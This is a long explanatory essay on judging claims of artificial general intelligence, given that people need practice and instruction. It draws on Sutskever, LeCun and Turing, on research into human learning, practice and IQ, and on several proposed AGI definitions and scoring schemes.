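# What counts as general intelligence when people also need practice and instruction

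## Why the human need for training matters to claims of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence as general as a person's. For decades the term referred to a distant goal of computer science, but some researchers now apply it to systems that anyone can use. Definitions differ on whether an AGI must already have a person's skills or only be able to learn them.

People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet they had to learn nearly everything they do for a living. An adult picked at random can't remove an appendix, land an airliner or play a strong game of chess. Training would give that person only some of these skills, and a surgeon with many years of training still can't land an airliner.

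The human need for training complicates using people as the standard for general intelligence in machines. If general intelligence means having all or most human skills, no person has it, even though people are the standard example. Defining it as the ability to acquire those skills fits people well, but then a test of finished skills, such as a medical licensing exam, doesn't measure it, because the test measures only what a candidate can do at the time, regardless of how they learned to do it.

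It helps to distinguish skill from learning ability. Skill is how well a person or system performs a given task now, however they became able to do it. Learning ability is how readily they acquire new skills from a given amount of instruction and practice.

In people, skill is decent evidence of learning ability, so the two are easy to confuse. Law graduates who take the same bar exam have spent about the same few years in law school, so a very high score suggests that someone learns law quickly. An examiner who didn't know whether the candidate had studied for three years or three thousand couldn't draw that conclusion.

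Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared two hypothetical students in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. Both take up competitive programming, in which contestants solve algorithm puzzles against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel picked the student with 100 hours. Sutskever agreed, and said that current models resemble the student with 10,000 hours, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. The thought experiment includes no data on real careers, but it shows how people can reach similar results after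 amounts of practice that differ a hundredfold.

### Sutskever's case that a person is not an AGI

Later in the interview, Sutskever said he thought the term AGI caught on as a reaction to an older term, "narrow AI". People complained that a chess program could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, and they asked for an AI that could do everything. Pretraining came later. It is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. More pretraining made a model better at more or less everything at once, so it seemed natural to expect a machine that would have every skill from the start.

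Sutskever thinks the two ideas together overshot the target. By their standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI". A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning, which accumulates over weeks or years and carries over from one task to the next.

Sutskever instead imagines producing a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows very little, and sending it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error on the job. Sutskever agreed when Patel said he was describing a mind that can learn to do every job, whereas OpenAI's charter, as Patel recalled it, describes a system that can do every job.

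This argument about the definition of AGI is hard to fault. If AGI means having every skill, then people don't qualify, and a definition that excludes the usual example of general intelligence needs revising. But we can't use the argument to judge any particular machine, since a model could have more skills than any person and learn poorly, or know little and learn very well. Sutskever also has a stake in defining AGI by the ability to learn, because his company plans to build a system that keeps learning after release. That ability is awkward to test, because an exam on the system's first day couldn't verify a claim to have built the 15-year-old. Someone would have to put the system to work and watch how it learns.

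The same human limits lead Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, to a different conclusion. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, they argue that current language models already count as AGI. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they reason that no individual can do every cognitive task, so it is unreasonable to require universal mastery of a machine, and that critics who demand instant learning expect more of a model than of a person. Their positive evidence, in her summary, is mostly performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, does not by itself entail general intelligence. The objection has force here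 because Chen and his colleagues, though they sensibly drop the demand for every skill, still rest much of their case on skills the models already have.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, would rather drop the word "general". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized". In December 2025 he went further and called human generality an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". LeCun, Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that a standard set by human abilities isn't truly general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that human competence reflects adaptation to a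 narrow range of tasks and meets no formal notion of generality.

LeCun's claim goes further than Sutskever's, which is that people lack knowledge they could acquire. If LeCun is right, there are also things people couldn't learn with any amount of training. Someone judging whether a machine matches people can accept Sutskever's claim without deciding whether LeCun is right, because the machine only has to match whatever generality people have.

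### Turing's plea for fair play

Alan Turing made the point about training early in the history of computers, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society whose typescript the Turing Archive dates to 20 February 1947. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer that Turing had designed but nobody had yet built. The University of Auckland's chronology *Alan Turing* lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

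Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built for that job must sometimes give no answer. A human mathematician, the objection goes, would search for new methods of proof and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that the machine deserved fair play. It could be set to give occasional wrong answers instead of no answer, and mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People overlook those blunders and give the mathematician another chance, but they would probably not do the same for the machine.

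Turing asked for "fair play for the machines" when testing their I.Q. A human mathematician, he said, "has always undergone an extensive training", which he likened to putting instruction tables, his term for programs, into a machine. He therefore thought we should not expect a machine to build up a great many instruction tables on its own, since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge either. He also argued that the machine needed contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. He thought chess might suit this purpose, since the opponent's moves would provide the contact automatically.

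Turing would not hold training against a machine, but he would not give it much credit for skills that its programmers had simply put in. A few minutes before making his plea, he had said that it would probably be quite easy to program the engine to beat an average chess player, and that such a win would mean little to him. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said. He pictured a machine that altered its own instructions as it ran, until it did worthwhile work in ways nobody had foreseen when they set it up. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and said that at that stage one would have to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

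### How a current model comes by its skills

Turing's programmers would have written the instruction tables by hand, whereas a language model gets its skills through training. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output, and it happens in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for lay readers.

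In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct piece. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.1 has an error of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of about 0.7. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples, and the work occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model gains skills as a by-product, because it predicts the next line of a legal argument or a computer program better if its weights have captured something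 about law or programming.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and trains the model on its own attempts. In the simple version Sutskever describes in the interview, developers give the model a problem, the model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, and something grades the solution. The training program then uses that one grade to adjust the weights behind every step, so that a good grade makes all of the steps more likely. The model learns nothing until the grade arrives, so learning from long tasks takes a lot of computation. The grade may come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

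Developers choose which problems to use at this stage, and their choice affects how a test score should be interpreted. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new practice environments, and he suspects that the teams take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests they want a new model to do well on. This is hearsay and a guess, but he used to run research at one of those companies, and the practice he describes could raise a model's skill on a test with little change in its ability to learn.

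After release, the weights of a given version normally stay the same. The model can still improve through in-context learning, using instructions, examples or feedback in its current input without changing its weights. Suppose a user invents a small language, types in a dozen sentences with translations and asks the model to translate a thirteenth. The model may well get it right, although nothing in its training contained that language, because it computes its answer from the examples and the rest of the input. When the conversation ends, the examples are lost, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* explained in August 2026, and a new conversation starts without them.

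The usual remedy is software that saves text outside the model, in a file or database, and puts the relevant parts back into the input next time. A model working on a long project can then look up what went wrong earlier, even though its weights haven't changed. Developers also train models further after release, which changes the weights and produces a new version for everyone. Globes reported that Sutskever's company seemed to have a model that updates its own weights as it reads a document, but the report relied on an investor's remark and unnamed experts.

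*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. The definition sets no minimum time for retaining them, so improvement that disappears with the conversation, as with the invented language, would seem to count. The framework also lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of learning that an AGI should be able to use, in the older psychological sense of learning from the consequences of one's actions. A developer's reinforcement learning takes place before release, and a model could get most of its skill from that training yet still be slow to learn from consequences once in use.

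Each of these might have a human counterpart. Patel mentioned that people have compared pretraining either to the years of childhood before anyone earns a living or to the whole of evolution. Sutskever saw similarities but doubted that pretraining has any human analogue. Reinforcement learning somewhat resembles practice with a coach or a marked exercise. In-context learning resembles following a briefing or copying a worked example, and the notes outside the model resemble a notebook.

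### The decisions a judge has to make

Someone assessing an AGI claim has several decisions to make, and it helps to make them in order because early choices change what would count as evidence later.

1. How much do practice and instruction explain of what skilled people can do, and how much do people still differ after the same training?
2. Is the claim about doing or about learning? An exam can support a claim that a model has a skill. A claim about learning needs a record of improvement.
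3. If the claim is about learning, which measure takes account of what the learner knew beforehand and how much practice it had?
4. What experience does each side bring to the test, and does a model's pretraining go on the same ledger as a person's schooling?
5. Which people are the comparison, and did they get the same instructions, tools and time as the machine? Beginners and professionals set very different marks.
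6. Are the tasks new to both sides? A person who has never seen a puzzle and a model that practised on a thousand like it are taking different tests.
7. How long must the learning last? An hour with an unfamiliar game is much less to ask than six months in a new job, where what someone learns in March has to be there in April.

The claims made in September 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are a case on which to try these decisions out.

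## Establish what practice and instruction do for people

For more than a century, psychologists have studied why some people do better than others on mental tests and how training changes a person's performance. The answers to these two questions are easy to confuse. Someone judging an AGI claim mostly needs to know how much a person can learn and how much teaching that takes, and an IQ score doesn't directly measure either.

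### What the g factor measures

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Scores on mental tests follow the same pattern. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. Spearman proposed that every score depends on one general factor, which he called g, and on a second factor specific to that test.

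Factor analysis extracts g from the correlations between test scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose a large group takes three tests, and the correlations are 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and shapes, and 0.42 between arithmetic and shapes. The method assumes that each person's score on a test is their level of g multiplied by a weight for that test, called its loading, plus a part unrelated to the other tests. With scores on a standard scale, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for shapes reproduce all three correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary. With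 a dozen tests, no set of loadings fits every correlation exactly, so a program looks for the set that comes closest.

This calculation uses only correlations, which reflect how people compare with one another. If everyone's scores doubled, the correlations and the loadings would stay the same. An ability that everyone has to the same degree, or that nobody has, contributes nothing to g. So g describes differences between people. It can't show that the human mind can do everything, or even a great deal. Nor does it prove that a single mechanism is behind the scores, because separate processes, each used in many tests, could produce the same correlations.

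Many psychologists now use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which puts g at the top and eight to ten broad abilities below it (*Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement*, 2025). Two of these are fluid ability, the capacity to reason and solve novel problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill built up through education and experience. Finding the next shape in a pattern tests fluid ability, while a vocabulary question tests crystallised ability.

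Crystallised ability is a sample of skills, but fluid ability isn't the same as learning ability. A fluid test gives people a few minutes with problems they haven't seen, and solving a new puzzle on the spot is different from getting better at something over six months. Investment theory, which *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (2025) tests, links the two. It holds that people use their general ability to learn whichever specific skills their surroundings offer and they care to learn. If so, people with high g should learn faster, which researchers can check.

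### How one student came to remember 79 digits

The best-known demonstration of what practice can do for one person involves memorizing random digits. An experimenter reads the digits aloud, one per second, and the subject repeats them in order. After a correct answer the next list is one digit longer, and after a mistake it is one digit shorter. Most people manage about seven digits. K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this task repeatedly to Steve Faloon, an undergraduate there. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not all practice makes perfect* that Faloon was about as typical a student as they could have hoped to find. When the three published the results in 1980, Faloon had reached 79 digits after some 230 hours of practice.

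*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes how Faloon learned to remember more digits. For four days he tried the usual tricks, reached eight or nine digits and reported that this was his limit. On the fifth day he suddenly passed ten. Faloon was a very good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he also used years and ages. He remembered 896, which can't be a running time, as the age of a very old man, 89.6.

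The experimenters checked this explanation by reading him lists that he couldn't turn into running times. His span, which then averaged 16 digits, fell by about 20%. When every group of digits could be read as a running time, his span rose by more than 25%. He also needed a way to keep the groups in order, so before each list he planned how to divide it into groups of three or four digits. He later combined these into larger groups. Another subject coded digits as dates and times of day but never developed such a plan. She stopped improving at about 18 digits and quit after about 100 hours.

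Faloon kept going for 264 sessions and reached 82 digits. The method could also be taught. A second runner learned it and had reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, although he too already knew many running times.

*Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) notes that Faloon's span for letters stayed at seven throughout his training with digits. Chase and Ericsson concluded that short-term memory reliably holds three or four items however much a person practises, and that Faloon had learned to store digits in long-term memory instead.

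Similarly, a chess master who sees a position from a real game for a few seconds can reproduce the board almost perfectly, while a novice recalls three or four pieces. When Chase and Herbert Simon placed the pieces at random, everyone did badly, including the masters. In a later experiment that Chase and Ericsson recount, people learned both go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. They then saw the same position twice, with the board rotated and the colours swapped between viewings. When they believed the position came from go, they recalled the stones that matter in go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku. When they believed it came from gomoku, the advantage reversed.

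### How far practice explains why some people are better

Faloon improved because he practised, but it doesn't follow that the best performers are the ones who practised most. If every chess player studied for exactly 5,000 hours, study would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could play well without it. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) insist on this distinction. They regard it as uncontroversial that training is necessary and can produce massive gains, but they dispute the stronger claim Ericsson and colleagues made in 1993, that differences in practice largely account for differences in final performance. Ericsson's group had found that the most accomplished young musicians reported around 10,000 hours of practising alone, thousands more than less accomplished ones. The group called this deliberate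 practice, meaning activity designed specifically to improve performance.

In 2014 Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled 88 studies that had measured both practice and performance, with more than 11,000 participants in total. They later corrected some of their figures, but the original ones still appear in other papers, such as *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016).

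| Field | Share of performance differences, as first published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |

Across all fields, the corrected share of the variance in performance that practice accounts for is 14%. Such percentages are squared correlations. Among 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, for example, practice correlated with tournament rating at 0.42, so it accounted for about 18% of the variance. The players who had become masters reported practicing for between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to get there, a nearly eightfold range. People don't remember their practice hours reliably, which weakens the correlations. When Hambrick and colleagues adjusted for this in an earlier set of studies, the share rose to 34% for chess and about 30% for music.

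People in the same profession have mostly had similar training, and training that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in results. So the tiny share for professions is no reason to think that a surgeon could skip medical school.

Ericsson and Kyle Harwell objected in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) that the 2014 analysis had defined deliberate practice too loosely. When they kept only the studies that met their own criteria, practice accounted for more than 50% of the variance after adjustment for measurement error, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020). Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had at one point rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in support of his view and some he had run himself.

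A definition made stricter after the results are in deserves suspicion. Still, an hour with a good teacher is surely worth more than an hour of casual practice, and a simple count of hours gives them equal weight. People who improve quickly may also enjoy practising and so do more of it, a problem that a stricter definition doesn't solve. If so, part of the correlation between practice and performance isn't an effect of practice. Even if Ericsson's figure is right, up to half of the differences between performers come from something else.

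### Whether some people learn faster at everything

One candidate for that other source is g. Many psychologists count quick learning as part of intelligence. Linda Gottfredson's definition, which *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* (2023) quotes, includes the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience". The practical evidence comes largely from employers. Personnel psychologists have found for decades that people who score higher on general mental tests tend to do better in training for very different kinds of work, as one would expect if g helps people learn almost anything.

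The usual measure of success in job training is a grade or an instructor's rating at the end of the course. This measure combines how fast trainees learned with how much they already knew, and people with high test scores often start out knowing more. To separate the two, researchers have to follow learners from one attempt to the next.

Ken Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon did this on a large scale in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had hoped to identify fast learners and study how they did it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*. They used 27 data sets from tutoring software, online courses and educational games, with 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, set out the model that the Carnegie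 Mellon team fitted. In simplified form it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × T

where p is the probability that a student answers correctly at the first try, and T is the number of earlier attempts at exercises on the same small skill. The starting level a and the learning rate b can both vary from student to student and from skill to skill.

A typical student started at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 on this scale with each attempt, enough to go from 65% to about 67%. Reaching 80% took about seven attempts. That number depended much more on initial knowledge than on learning rate. Students a quarter of the way up the ranking for initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, while those three-quarters of the way up needed about 4. At the same points in the ranking for learning rate, students needed 8 and 7. Koedinger's team called the similarity in learning rates an "astonishing regularity",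 and The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* presented it as a reason to hope that "anyone can learn anything they want", given well-designed exercises and some effort.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found it among more than 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) analyzed more than 612,000 student interactions in college chemistry and found that initial knowledge varied strongly, while the learning rate hardly depended on a student's preparation in mathematics.

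There are good reasons to doubt that people are nearly equal as learners and differ mainly in what they already know. One is that their learning rates are somewhat less similar than the word "astonishing" suggests. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018 per attempt, a fifth of the typical rate.

Skycak raises a more serious objection in *Critique of Paper*. The model starts measuring learning at the first exercise, but students have usually had a lesson by then. A student who understood the lesson at once and one who already knew the material both start high, so the model can't distinguish them. It therefore counts some fast learning from instruction as initial knowledge.

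Lee and colleagues found a problem in the estimates. They refitted the same model to the data sets they could obtain, keeping only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in initial knowledge barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20 data sets where the comparison was possible. The median change across all 20 was an increase of 118%. They also fitted short and long runs of practice separately in nine data sets, and the spread in learning rates was larger for the short runs in every one. In data from 51 high-school geometry students, for example, a student one standard deviation above the average learned about 1.4 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it in the long runs, and about three times as fast in the short runs.

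Lee and colleagues suggest some plausible reasons why this happens, but they don't settle the question. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to hundreds of attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. Tutoring programs also tend to move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the quickest learners make few attempts. Short runs of attempts contain less information about each student, which may also distort the estimates.

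I trust the finding about initial knowledge but consider the one about equal learning rates unproven. The two readings also conflict less than they seem to, because prior knowledge partly comes from earlier learning. A child who consistently learns slightly faster than others will start each new course knowing more, and a model fitted to that course will include this advantage in initial knowledge.

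The shape of a learning curve may reveal little about the learner. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) uses a simple model of a learner who meets one situation after another and masters each the first time it comes up. If there are 100 equally common situations, the learner can expect to have mastered about 63% of them after 100 encounters. If a few situations are common and most are rare, progress is fast at first and then very slow. Novikov concludes that the curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur. The model leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle a new case because it resembles an old one, which is a large omission when the subject is intelligence. Still, it is a reason not to infer that two learners work alike because their curves look alike.

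### Schooling, repeated tests and transfer

Practice can also raise IQ scores. A person who takes the same kind of IQ test twice usually gains a few points the second time, without any teaching in between. The tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The obvious explanation for the gain is that the person is more familiar with the questions, not more intelligent.

Years of school do more than that. People who stay in education longer have higher scores, which may be because schooling raises scores or because high scorers choose to stay. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies designed to separate these explanations. Some studies compared children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. Others used changes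 in the law that kept pupils in school longer, and the rest adjusted for an earlier test score.

Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) report in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* that the gains differ by study design. Starting school a year earlier added 5.23 points, an extra year of compulsory schooling added 2.06, and a year of higher education added 1.20. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) gives a larger figure for compulsory schooling, based on a reform in Norway. The government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas, and more than 100,000 men gained an average of 3.7 points for each extra year.

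The effect of higher education is the least certain of these, because no law makes people go to university, so researchers have to adjust for childhood IQ. Childhood tests are imperfect, and adjusting for them removes only part of the difference between those who go and those who don't. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in data on people born in Britain in 1970, the estimated gain shrank to 0.4 points a year.

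It is less clear what the extra points consist of. School mainly trains crystallised ability, according to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020), though it may also raise scores on memory and reasoning tests by teaching strategies and test-taking skills. So a gain of several IQ points could come from useful habits, without making it any easier for the person to learn to fly a plane.

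Research on transfer supports the more modest interpretation. Near transfer is when training on one task improves performance on a similar one. Far transfer is when it improves something quite different, as would happen if chess lessons raised marks in mathematics. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of how chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises affect other abilities. The average effects were small to moderate, but they were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those where the comparison group also did an engaging activity instead of nothing. This would happen if much of the apparent benefit came from novelty and expectation.

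Gobet and Sala (2022) take a firmer view than before in *Cognitive Training*, concluding that the overall effect of far transfer is null, with little or no real variation between kinds of training. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about general perceptual and cognitive training for athletes. Norris and colleagues' explanation is that someone who practises an unfamiliar memory task develops a new mental routine for it, which helps only with other tasks that have nearly the same structure.

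This need not conflict with the schooling results. Ten years of school give students practice in reading, arithmetic, classifying things and answering unusual questions from people they don't know, which covers much of what is in an IQ test. A broad curriculum can therefore raise many scores through near transfer alone.

### How much of the standard comes from culture

Even tasks that seem to measure basic mental abilities depend on upbringing. *The cultural construction of “executive function”* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) examines executive function, the psychologists' term for deliberate control over one's own attention and behaviour. In a standard test, children sort cards by colour and then switch to sorting the same cards by shape. Children in industrialised countries can usually do this by age five.

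The researchers gave this and other common tests to 283 children in Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region on the border between Namibia and Angola. In Kunene, some children attended school and others never had. After adjustment for age and sex, unschooled Kunene children were far less likely than British children to switch rules. They also named about 15 fewer items from a category such as animals in two minutes, and the lists they could repeat were on average more than one word shorter. At least 90% of each group passed checks that they understood these tasks, so confusion about the instructions probably doesn't explain the differences.

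Schooling accounted for only part of the difference. Kunene children who attended good schools switched rules more often than their unschooled neighbours but less often than British children. They were barely better than their unschooled neighbours at naming items. Growing up around books, forms and adults who went to school seems to matter too. Schooled and unschooled families may differ in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of lessons.

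Adults show the same pattern. In older research that Kroupin and colleagues describe, unschooled Kpelle farmers in West Africa easily sorted cards by one feature. When asked to sort them again by another, 35% didn't, despite unlimited time and explanations, and 84% never made a third sort. These adults were competent at running farms and households, but had never had a reason to re-sort cards.

Human intelligence is still general, first of all because people can learn a very wide range of things from fairly modest instruction. In Koedinger's data, people learned fractions, physics, Chinese and programming, usually with a handful of attempts per small skill. But the instruction is modest only when counted per skill. One of the data sets on primary-school fractions divides the subject into 194 skills, and at seven attempts each that comes to well over a thousand exercises. The range is also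 wide partly because people developed each of these subjects and then arranged it so that others could learn it.

A human standard of general intelligence doesn't require much transfer between distant skills. Training in chess doesn't make a grandmaster better at law, so it would be unfair to mark a machine down for the same limitation. The standard also doesn't require learning without teachers, because people raised without schools don't acquire school skills on their own. A machine that needs instruction before it can do a job is in the same position as any human recruit, and the comparison then depends on how much instruction each needs and how many different jobs each can learn that way.

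## Decide whether the claim is about doing or about learning

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv sort AGI claims by whether the system must do its tasks out of the box or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. In their scheme, the tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

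The answers combine into eight kinds of claim, and a system can easily satisfy one kind and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring and the evidence is now old, but newer models could meet and fail the same definitions.

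### Definitions that ask what a system can do

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a claim about doing, specifically doing work that people get paid for. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, though researchers still quote the old definition.

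No person comes close to meeting the charter's definition. An untrained adult outperforms other people at hardly any job, and a good radiologist outperforms most people at reading scans but can't do most other jobs. The definition sets a threshold for effects on work, which can reasonably be higher than any individual could reach. But this means a system could fall well short of it and still be as general as a person.

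The charter also doesn't specify how much on-the-job training a system may have, such as the months a new accountant needs to learn how a firm works. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd turns the economic test into a hiring decision in which you would have to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. He thought AI clearly didn't meet this test in spring 2026. The hiring version takes learning into account, because employers care how fast a candidate will pick up the work. Todd also rejects the defence that models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them. He argues that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI.

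*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks don't count. Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging. The company's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, builds on this scale.

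The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, so presumably they would compare its reading of scans with that of radiologists. A Competent AGI therefore has to match the median radiologist, the median tax lawyer and the median translator, which no one person does. An untrained adult would be around the median at things nearly everyone learns, such as following a story, and unskilled in the professions. An excellent radiologist would be an Expert in one field and unskilled in most others. If most of the tasks were specialist work, both people would be Emerging overall.

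Whether it does is an open question, because Morris and colleagues don't provide a task list. They also decline to set the share of tasks that a system must pass, and they note that people are generally intelligent even though individuals perform unevenly. Their rule for refuting a claim is more definite. A tester can show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately.

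Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance, but their levels grade performance. In 2015 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that isn't specialised but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Morris and colleagues match this definition to their Competent level, along with one by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that requires a machine to be able to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The eager 15-year-old that Sutskever imagines would meet Shanahan's definition but perform far below the median radiologist, so it doesn't belong at the Competent level.

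Another criticism is that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, with every system either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality. The fourth requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains. The five-level scale is an improvement because a system that can do a third of what people do is neither narrow nor as general as a person.

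### How to score a model against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to derive ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI.

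Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, 2 points are for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. Graders judge by hand whether the system has each ability, using sample tasks and any available tests.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 for knowledge and 7 for reasoning. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or applying a formatting rule that colleagues agreed on that week. These scores are now dated, and later ones are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and *A minimal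 dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original table.

This definition avoids the problem of the composite professional. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how and don't expect one system to combine the knowledge of all educated people. A radiologist would get no credit for radiology and would score about the same as any other graduate. An adult who left school early would lose points mainly in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which together are worth 30 points. Sample questions in these domains include an integral and the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule.

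Schooling affects the rest of the battery too. The point for adapting to an unstated rule comes from a card-sorting test, and many unschooled Kpelle farmers in West Africa didn't re-sort cards when asked. Even a graduate would probably score below 100, since Hendrycks and colleagues say the full score represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. For example, Vision includes 3 points for producing images and short videos, and few well-educated adults can make a video without a camera.

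About nine-tenths of the points go to what a system can already do when the test starts. Memory storage is the main exception, and a model could score 90 without it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. If they had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero overall.

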